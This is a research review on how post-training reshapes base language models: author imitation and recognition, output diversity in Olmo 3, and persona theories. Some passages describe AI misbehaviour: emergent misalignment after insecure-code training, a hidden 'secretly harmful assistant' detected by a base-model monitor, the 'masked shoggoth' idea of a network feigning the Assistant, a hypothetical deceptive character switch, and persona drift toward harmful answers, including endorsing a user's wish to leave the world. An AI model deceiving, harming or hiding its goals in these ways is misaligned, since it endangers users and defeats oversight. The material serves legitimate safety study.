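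The most direct test would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same writing samples to imitate, then apply classifiers like those of Wang and colleagues to the results. Reinhart's and Milička's teams came closest, but they measured general features of the text. Wang and colleagues tested imitation of individual writers but included no base models, and OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4o. There is good evidence that post-training changes a model's default style, but little evidence on how much of its ability to imitate a given person remains.

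### Recognising a writer

Recognising a person's voice draws on the same knowledge as imitating it, but the model only has to produce a name, which takes a few tokens. An imitation has to hold up for hundreds of tokens, and a single phrase typical of the model can spoil it. Post-training might therefore damage imitation badly and leave recognition almost intact.

The early evidence is anecdotal. One user of GPT-4's base model gave it comments from the forum LessWrong, each followed by the words "comment by", and checked the next-token probabilities. For a member with more than 11,000 comments, the model assigned about 92% of the probability to the right name. For a less active member, it assigned only 6% to the right name, but that was about 1,100 times the probability it assigned to her name after someone else's comment on the same post. For davinci-002, a weaker base model, the same ratio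 was only four.

Chat models gave mixed results. In some conversations, ChatGPT listed famous AI researchers who write nothing like the real author. When another user asked GPT-4's chat version to complete the quotation with the author's name, it named the active member in all ten attempts. This wording probably helped because it turned the question back into text continuation. The famous names seem to reflect the Assistant's tendency to give common answers, and don't prove that the model failed to recognise the writer.

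The content of the comments also helped. The prompt didn't mention LessWrong, but the base model gave substantial probability only to people who comment there, probably because it could infer the forum from the text. The user chose a handful of comments, so we can't tell from them how often the model would be right in general.

*One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tests more systematically whether a model's probabilities carry information about style. The method has three steps.

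1. A language model rewrites every text in a neutral style.
2. A second model receives a text by a candidate author in both versions, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text.
3. The researchers measure how probable that second model finds the real wording of the disputed text.

The neutral version already supplies the content, so a candidate's sample should raise the text's probability mainly if the two share a style. The predicted author is the candidate whose samples raise it most. Small differences per token are enough, because they add up over the text. If a 200-token text has an average log-probability of −2.30 per token after one writer's sample and −2.35 after another's, the total difference is 10, which makes the text about 22,000 times more probable after the first writer's sample.

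On three collections of fiction, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model identified the right author 44%, 52% and 72% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71%, 70% and 89%, better than models that other researchers had trained specifically to compare authors. On a noisy collection of business emails, both models were right about 22% of the time.

The researchers also compared their method with asking a model whether two texts had the same author. With models of 24 billion weights, their method had an average F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches) of 74.9. The better of two prompting methods scored 57.3, so the probabilities contained information that the models' answers did not reflect.

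This supports the idea behind the forum anecdotes, but it tests a narrower ability. The model chose among candidates whose writing was in the prompt, so it didn't need to recognise anyone from memory. The comparison with prompting also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because only the probability method used thousands of labelled pairs to set its threshold and a set of similar texts for calibration. Without the calibration texts, it still scored 70.3, well above prompting.

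### Tests on unpublished writing

By 2026, a post-trained model could name some writers from text that had never been online. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper in The Argument, describes how she gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished drafts and asked who wrote them. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that the model named her from 125 words of a political column. To check that the model wasn't using hidden information about her account, she had a friend repeat the test on another computer, and the friend got the same result.

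Piper points out that a political column is an easy case because its subject narrows the list of likely authors. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, Claude also recognised her in two harder texts, a school progress report and, after about 500 words, an unpublished fantasy novel. ChatGPT guessed Freddie deBoer for the report and the fantasy writer K. J. Parker for the novel, while Gemini guessed Duncan Sabien for the report.

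Other people got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) recounts that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify its author, the columnist Megan McArdle, and fewer words of a eulogy from which she had removed the most specific details. In *Claude knows who you are*, a much less prominent blogger says the model recognised several of his texts, although this depended on how much of each text it received. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports another successful identification from an extract of Tom Chivers's 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have memorised the book.

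The text was unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the passage itself. To name Piper, it must have linked some combination of her style, interests and opinions to her name during training, and post-training didn't erase that link. Semafor also reports that Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names, as one would expect if recognition relies on training data.

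None of these tests establishes an error rate. Most participants were professional writers with a large body of work online, and people who get a striking result are more likely to publish it. If Claude also named Piper as the author of many columns that other people wrote on similar subjects, its correct identifications of her writing would mean much less.

*Truesight*, a LessWrong post that proposes a benchmark for recognising writers from their text, suggests several controls: removing names and places, having another model paraphrase the text, and including private authors who can't be in the training data. It also recommends making the model choose from a fixed list, or reading its probabilities, because post-training may have taught it not to speculate about who someone is. Otherwise, a refusal would look the same as a failure to recognise the writer.

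Claude Opus 4.7 may have done better than its rivals and predecessors because it learned more about individual writers in pretraining, or because post-training made it better at using what it had learned. Outsiders can't tell without the base versions of these models.

### Speaking voices

Models that generate speech can imitate a person's literal voice. GPT-4o takes in and produces sound with the same network that handles text, so a recording of the user is part of the context it continues. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. This resembles a base model continuing the user's side of a conversation, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

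OpenAI used two safeguards. In post-training, every example answer used the voice in the system message, one of a set the company had recorded with actors. A separate classifier also checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice differs from the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false.

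Post-training made imitation of the user's voice rare but did not eliminate it, so OpenAI needed a second safeguard. It says that unintentional voice generation remains a weakness of the model, and it relies on a classifier outside the network to filter out the remaining cases and keep the risk small.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The model may still name a speaker if the words themselves reveal who is speaking, as with a famous quotation.

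Such refusals make it hard for outsiders to measure what the model can recognise in audio. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models handled well. It had often refused the task, even when asked only to name a musical genre.

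## How much variety do the outputs lose, and at which stage?

Post-trained models give much more similar answers to the same prompt than base models do. In the Olmo 3 family, the finished chat and reasoning models kept only about a third of the base model's variety in meaning, even though their wording often became more varied. Most of the loss happened during SFT, and the sharpness of the drop seems to depend on the training data. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. A different kind of prompt can bring some of the rest back.

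### Wording and meaning

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ. Researchers measure it in several ways. The simplest is to count distinct word sequences, but this can be misleading. Suppose two models each suggest a name for a grey cat four times.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| How about Smoky? | I'd call her Smoky. |
| You could call her Smoky. | I'd call her Ash. |
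| Smoky would suit her. | I'd call her Pebble. |
| I'd go for Smoky. | I'd call her Misty. |

Each set contains 12 pairs of neighbouring words. All 12 are distinct in model A's set, but model B's set has only 6 distinct pairs. Counting distinct pairs therefore makes model A look twice as varied, even though model A suggests only one name.

Sentence embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 if every answer means the same thing and close to 1 if the answers are unrelated.

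The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different answers. It is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table divided by the number of answers. If 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas, the score is 2. If 12 express one idea and 4 the other, it is about 1.75.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares measures of variety on sets of story continuations written by people. Each set contained either five different continuations or five paraphrases of a single one. In one collection, counting distinct word sequences was about as accurate as chance (51%) at telling the two kinds of set apart, while sentence embeddings were 76% to 85% accurate. In two other collections, counting word sequences was more accurate (68% to 77%), but still less so than embeddings.

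### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Early researchers attributed the loss of variety to particular training methods. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that outputs were less varied after RLHF than after SFT, and others later identified DPO or SFT as the cause. To find the stage responsible, Karouzos and colleagues gave all 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints the same 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. For the Think models, which reason before they answer, the researchers scored only the final answer.

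The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so diversity in the Instruct line did not fall as steadily as the table suggests. It fell to 38% of the base level after Think SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct SFT, and then fell again.

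Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers dropped from about 3.4 to 1.8. On school mathematics, 16 answers from the Think model were equivalent to only 1.3 different ones. The Think model's stories varied less in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, but more in wording, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80. Model A in the cat example showed a similar pattern. Some of the rise may only mean that the base model repeated itself a lot, as base models tend to do when sampling strongly favours likely words.

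Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. The lower the temperature, the more sampling favours the likeliest tokens. When they raised the base model's temperature to 1.0 (with a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens), its semantic diversity rose from 0.323 to 0.368. The losses therefore look slightly smaller than they would with the base model at its recommended setting.

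*I've Seen How This Goes* also measured variety across the training stages, using the older Olmo 2 7B with every model at temperature 1.0. Its score reflects how hard each answer is for another language model to predict after reading the other answers, with a deduction for incoherent text. On everyday requests, the base model scored 0.481, falling to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages for Olmo 3, but SFT again had the largest effect and reinforcement learning almost none.

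### Training data or training method?

Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data as the cause because the Think and Instruct lines go through the same methods in the same order, yet lose variety at different stages. Two related models wrote the Think SFT answers, so a model trained to imitate those answers learns a narrow range. The Instruct SFT answers come from more sources. Training on them restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think data had removed, which would be hard to explain if SFT always narrowed a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that SFT can leave outputs either less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset.

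This isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the Instruct data differs from the Think data in tasks and format as well as sources, and the Instruct model started from a checkpoint that had already lost most of its variety. Both lines also end at almost the same level of variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but that raising the final level probably requires a different method. That is compatible with the earlier argument that the objective behind RLHF and DPO itself favours a single peak.

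The RL-Zero models are limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of them learned much less than Instruct and Think. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The type of reward also mattered. The model rewarded for following explicit instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88%.

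The reasoning format might also reduce variety, if reasoning before answering leads a model to similar answers on every attempt. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so that they answered immediately. On most tasks the answers stayed just as similar, while accuracy dropped (from 93% to 75% on GSM8K). The Instruct models, which never write out their reasoning, had also lost most of their variety. The researchers conclude that the loss is in the models' weights, not the reasoning format.

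Summaries are an exception that the paper's text doesn't discuss. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without the reasoning, its diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, beating the reference summary in only 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

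When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, because a question usually has more wrong answers than correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, diversity over all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Among correct programs it fell from 0.123 to 0.091, so about a tenth of the overall drop remains when incorrect programs are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues report that this share is 38% for MBPP, another programming test, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints on its answer.

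The calculation needs at least two correct answers to a problem. A weak model produces these mainly on easy problems, so the two models' scores for correct answers aren't based on quite the same problems.

One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, also lost diversity among its correct answers, even though it kept all of the base model's overall diversity. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, but the reward reduced the diversity of its correct programs from 0.123 to 0.071, while its wrong ones stayed diverse.

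Variety among attempts is useful in mathematics, where a user can sample many solutions and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. The Think model gained 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time and partly because near-identical attempts add little information.

### Fiction at four checkpoints

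Stories have no correct answers, so researchers can't separate good variety from bad in the same way. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used human stories as the reference instead. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a writing workshop and 100 from a self-publishing website, and cut each off at four points. They then had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write five continuations from each point.

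One measure of how a story moves between topics is the standard deviation of the distances in meaning between neighbouring sentences, divided by their mean. Human writers, who stay with a subject for a while and then jump, scored 0.105 on the *New Yorker* stories. The base model scored 0.096, the SFT model 0.089 and the final model 0.081. The later models moved more evenly, though not more slowly.

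The researchers also used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence. The table gives approximate percentages for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Sentences labelled as | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |

Li and colleagues' percentages don't support their statement that the final model is farther from the human stories than the base model on each of these measures. The base model has 27 points more conflict than the human stories and the final model has 12.5 points less, while both differ from the human neutral share by 16 points. In three other model families, post-training lowered the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from between 55% and 68% to between 33% and 39%, compared with about 41% in the human stories. Post-training makes fiction calmer than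 the human originals, but the base models were further from them in this respect.

The results for style are stronger evidence that the outputs lose variety. Compared with the human continuations, style varied six times as much across the base model's continuations but only about half as much across the final model's. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection a story came from, although *New Yorker* fiction differs clearly from the other two. Among the five continuations of a single opening, variation fell to 83% of the base level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO. In this experiment DPO reduced variety more than SFT did, even though the SFT step also switched from raw text to a chat template.

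Li and colleagues found that the final model's style is farther from that of the *New Yorker* stories than the base model's was. Since those stories were professionally edited, they argue against seeing the change as editorial discipline. They did not survey readers, and they make no claim about which stories are better.

### Tasks that need unpredictability

Some tasks call for varied answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly more common. Llama Instruct answered 7 most of the time, and three versions trained with the Tulu recipe also gave 7 too often. The version with only SFT was the least skewed of the four post-trained versions. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

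Asking for ten numbers in a row made the answers more evenly spread but no more random. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats. The post-trained models most often produced none, as people do when they try to make up a random sequence.

Predictability is a disadvantage against an opponent. West and Potts had the models play hide and seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A player who chose each place with equal probability would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and its Llama Instruct version won 31.0%. The base model also lost less heavily than the Instruct version at rock paper scissors.

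Raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the log-odds of the favourite over an alternative exceeded 14, which is more than a million to one. Sampling at temperature 2 would halve log-odds of 14 to 7, and the favourite would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the alternative.

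### The preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward includes a bonus for typical text, which the researchers estimate by the probability that a base model gives it:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α × log p_base(y|x)

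Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which strengthens the base model's existing preferences. Among equally good jokes or stories, the bias therefore shifts probability further towards those the base model already favoured. In the earlier example, equal rewards left a plain reply four times as likely as an unusual one. With α and β both at 0.1, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. With α at 0.3 and β unchanged, it becomes 256 to 1.

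To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer scored higher for helpfulness. It tended to, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These values can't go directly into the formula, because the test used log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Probable text may also be clearer, in which case raters had a good reason to prefer it.

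Human raters can't be the main cause of the lost variety in Olmo 3. The Think line lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference data, and its DPO pairs compare a larger model's answers with a smaller one's, with no human rater choosing between them. The larger model could have learned typicality bias from people, but the two-source SFT data is a more direct explanation for the Think line. Typicality bias is a more plausible cause in models trained on human comparisons.

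### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalised sampling. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Verbalised sampling asks for five jokes in one reply, each with its probability. The idea is that a chatbot that favours the most typical reply will give the most typical joke when asked for one, but several different jokes when asked for a range of them.

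In 100 responses to a prompt to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet produced California 95 times and only one other state. With verbalised sampling, California came up 5 times and the answers covered 20 states. On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of ordinary prompts. In one comparison, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

Most of this gain comes from asking for a list, and also asking for probabilities adds little. The table shows averages over the models tested in *Verbalized Sampling*.

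| Measure | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of poems (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Diversity of stories (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Diversity of jokes (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Share of valid answers found, e.g. US states (%) | 10 | 64 | 67 |

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalised sampling does about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

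These results are evidence of suppression, because the other jokes and states must still be in the model's weights. They also qualify Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. That study tested only one such change, removing the reasoning, and asking for a list restores more variety.

Still, a varied list doesn't prove that the base model's distribution has survived. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which is how the post-trained Llama models produced number sequences that were evenly distributed but not random. Asking for a list also helps only users who know to ask for alternatives.

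### Is narrower output better output?

Much of the variety lost in post-training is not worth keeping, and a user who wants one good story would choose the less varied model. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare the post-trained models' stories with the base model's, and the final Think and Instruct models each won 97.3% of the comparisons. The RL-Zero models, which had kept nearly all of their variety on this task, won only about half.

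The 97% figure probably exaggerates the difference in writing ability. The judge was a post-trained model and may favour the Assistant's style. A base model may also fail to treat a writing prompt as a request, and then it loses because it didn't write a story. Such failures would also raise its diversity score, so they would inflate both the apparent loss of variety and the apparent gain in quality.

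Human judges gave a more mixed verdict on poems. West and Potts ran contests on four topics, each with five poems from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and five from each of two post-trained versions. A poem from the base model ranked highest for originality in all four contests. The base model never won on pleasantness, and it won once on overall preference. Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest one (0.34). Four contests are thin evidence, but they suggest that training on preferences does little to reward originality.

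Judging stories one at a time also misses how similar they are to each other. If a thousand users ask for a short story, each may get a better one than the base model would have written, but the thousand stories may have much the same plot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

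Losing variety matters little when the task is to summarise a news article. It matters more on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, because a narrow range of answers could favour one side of a dispute. Both final models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't show which viewpoints disappear. In a separate test of whether answers contradict one another, the Think model's answers to these prompts still conflicted slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's answers agreed slightly more often.

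## What becomes of the other characters a base model can play?

After post-training, a model can still play other characters, such as a pirate or a villain, on request, and some conversations shift it away from the Assistant without anyone asking. The directions in the network that represent traits such as malice form early in pretraining and still work in the finished model. But the Assistant differs from the other characters in that its preferences affect what the model expects other people to write, and post-trained models process the Assistant's text differently from everyone else's.

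### A simulator and its characters

The best-known account of characters in base models is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do but have no goals. On this view the network is a simulator, and the characters in its text are "simulacra" that exist only while it runs. A model writing a scene between a detective and a thief predicts both, and may have either one fail if that fits the story. The essay argues that a model trained only to predict could simulate agents with any goals, so a character's goals are no evidence of any goals the network has.

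Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot picks nothing, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot may name a violin, then a guitar when the user regenerates the reply. (A model that reasons privately could write the object down first.) Shanahan and colleagues think a model's character works the same way. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out. They conclude that a base model has no true voice behind its roles.

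Their paper is about base models, so it leaves open what post-training does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, the author says he had assumed that ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator and become a system that pursues helpfulness. He changed his mind after the blogger nostalgebraist described ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant".

### The persona selection model

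Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned the second possibility into a theory of post-training. Pretraining teaches the network a range of characters, including many guesses about what an AI assistant might be like. Each training example is then evidence about which guess is right:

p(character | request, answer) ∝ p(character) × p(answer | request, character)

On this theory, post-training makes characters who would have given the training answers more probable and the rest less probable. Korbak and colleagues similarly interpret RLHF as a Bayesian update, but their update is over whole answers rather than the kinds of people who would write them. The model still has a distribution over characters after training, so a long or unusual conversation can shift it again. The theory is compatible with the model learning new skills and sometimes breaking character.

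Its main support comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Models trained to add security flaws to code also began to express a wish to harm people, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained to use outdated names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The table applies the formula to insecure code, with invented numbers.

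| What the Assistant might be | Probability before training | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| Careless programmer | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Malicious programmer | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.997 |

After one example of insecure code, carelessness is the most likely explanation because careless programmers are common. After five, malice is almost certain, because each example adds evidence of malice while the starting probability is counted only once. The theory also explains why the wider change disappears when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. A well-meaning programmer would also write it if asked, so the example is no longer evidence of malice.

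In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless people, the reader argued, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. One of the authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate. About a sixth of them, for instance, gave every user full access to a file for no apparent reason. The disagreement is about the table's third column. If careless programmers wrote such code as often as malicious ones, no number of examples would favour malice over carelessness. The reader also argued more broadly that predictions would be worth more than explanations of known results.

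Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested one such prediction. If post-trained models play characters learned in pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise those characters in their text. Amram gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct a hidden instruction to play an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user but acts helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. The Olmo 3 base model scored each remaining answer by how much more probable it was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant than after a neutral description:

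score = log p(answer | harmful description) − log p(answer | neutral description)

With scores summed over 30 answers, the base model ranked the secretly harmful source above the ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram asked directly which instruction had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 48% and the Instruct model that wrote them scored 36%.

This result is a success for the theory, but it has limits. The hidden character came from an instruction rather than post-training, so the result doesn't show where the Assistant came from. The Olmo 3 base model's midtraining data also included billions of tokens of assistant-style text. When the models wrote only number sequences, the base model couldn't distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them.

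### Could post-training do more than select a character?

One rival view is that post-training gives the network itself preferences. Pretraining scores each prediction separately, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the consequences of a whole answer. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. As developers do more of it, the characters from pretraining may matter less. A commenter on the post argued that the distinction between the Assistant and the network would no longer hold as reinforcement learning made models less like text predictors.

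In the most extreme version, known online as the "masked shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals and only pretends to be the Assistant. Marks and colleagues doubt this because post-trained models usually behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem. A network with its own stable goals would presumably show some sign of them there, although this test would not detect a network that pursued its goals only in chats.

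In a milder version, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains the model to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole still deceives the user, and studying only the characters would not reveal it.

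A different objection is that post-training can't select the Assistant if pretraining contains nobody like it. *LLMs Roleplay Characters* points out that developers first specified how the Assistant should behave (cheerful, friendly, truthful, never embarrassing to the company) and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. The first chatbots had no earlier chatbots of their kind to imitate. Nostalgebraist's well-known 2025 essay "the void" discusses how underdefined this character is. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* raised the later example of GPT-4o, some of whose conversations had a parasitic quality that may have no precedent in human writing. The commenter suspected that training for user engagement had produced it.

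Marks and colleagues compare post-training to the evolution of limbs. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper look very different, but both are modified versions of the same ancestral forelimb. The Assistant could likewise differ from every character in the pretraining data and still be built from them. This is plausible, and in one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. But the comparison makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any new character could count as a modified old one. The objection that the Assistant resembles no character in the pretraining data has also weakened, because recent data contains a great deal of text about and by chatbots.

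### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for characters inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Combining five instructions per role with the same 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another language model checked whether the answers fitted the role. The researchers averaged each original model's internal activity over the answers that did, representing each role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

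Between 4 and 19 dimensions were enough to capture 70% of the differences between roles. The most important one was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and hermits were at one end, and reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activity fell almost at the consultants' end of this dimension but near the middle of the others. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

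axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity over all other roles

and found that it pointed in much the same direction as the first dimension.

Lu and colleagues tested whether base models have this axis by taking it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the activity of the base versions. When completing openings such as "My job is to", the base models then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and a religious purpose less often. The base models wrote this text themselves, unlike in the earlier comparison of the two Gemma versions. The result suggests that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters, and that the model learned to treat it as an AI later.

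Pushing the instruct models' activity away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on other characters. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, normally replied that it was Qwen. When pushed, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Post-training seems to have suppressed these characters, since the models played them without retraining and their weights must therefore still contain what is needed to do so.

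### When models drift away from the Assistant

A conversation can have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or editing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Questions about the model's inner experience, emotional confessions and requests for a particular literary voice all moved the models away from the Assistant. Imitating a writer therefore seems to require some distance from the Assistant, which fits the poor imitations that prompted chatbots produced.

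The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the movement was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. That content explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Practical questions brought a model back towards the Assistant even after it had been playing another character.

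Harmful answers were more likely further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, though the role also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation, Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Because the users were simulated, these experiments can't show how often this happens with real people.

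The researchers also tried holding models in place with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves activity at 3 up to 5 and leaves activity at 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers that role-play had produced, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

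### Traits that form early and last

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour through the training of Olmo 3 7B. For each trait, at each of 17 checkpoints, the model wrote about a character with the trait and one with the opposite trait. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity in the second case from its average activity in the first to get a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. They then added this vector to a model's activity and measured how much more strongly the trait appeared in its answers.

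Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work, so the traits may have formed sooner. Malice reached its full effect almost at once, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, well above the near-zero similarity expected between two random directions in such a high-dimensional space. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked in the finished Instruct model.

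Post-training reduced their effect, mostly at the DPO stage. SFT weakened only rudeness, probably because its example answers are polite. Malice and sycophancy became harder to bring out after DPO, and RLVR added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only strengthens or weakens a persona.

That describes these four traits well, but a character consists of more than broad traits. A model could keep a general direction for rudeness but lose the particular way one novelist's villains are rude. The vectors can't measure that loss, so they provide little evidence about how many individual characters survive in detail.

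### Whose preferences decide a coin toss?

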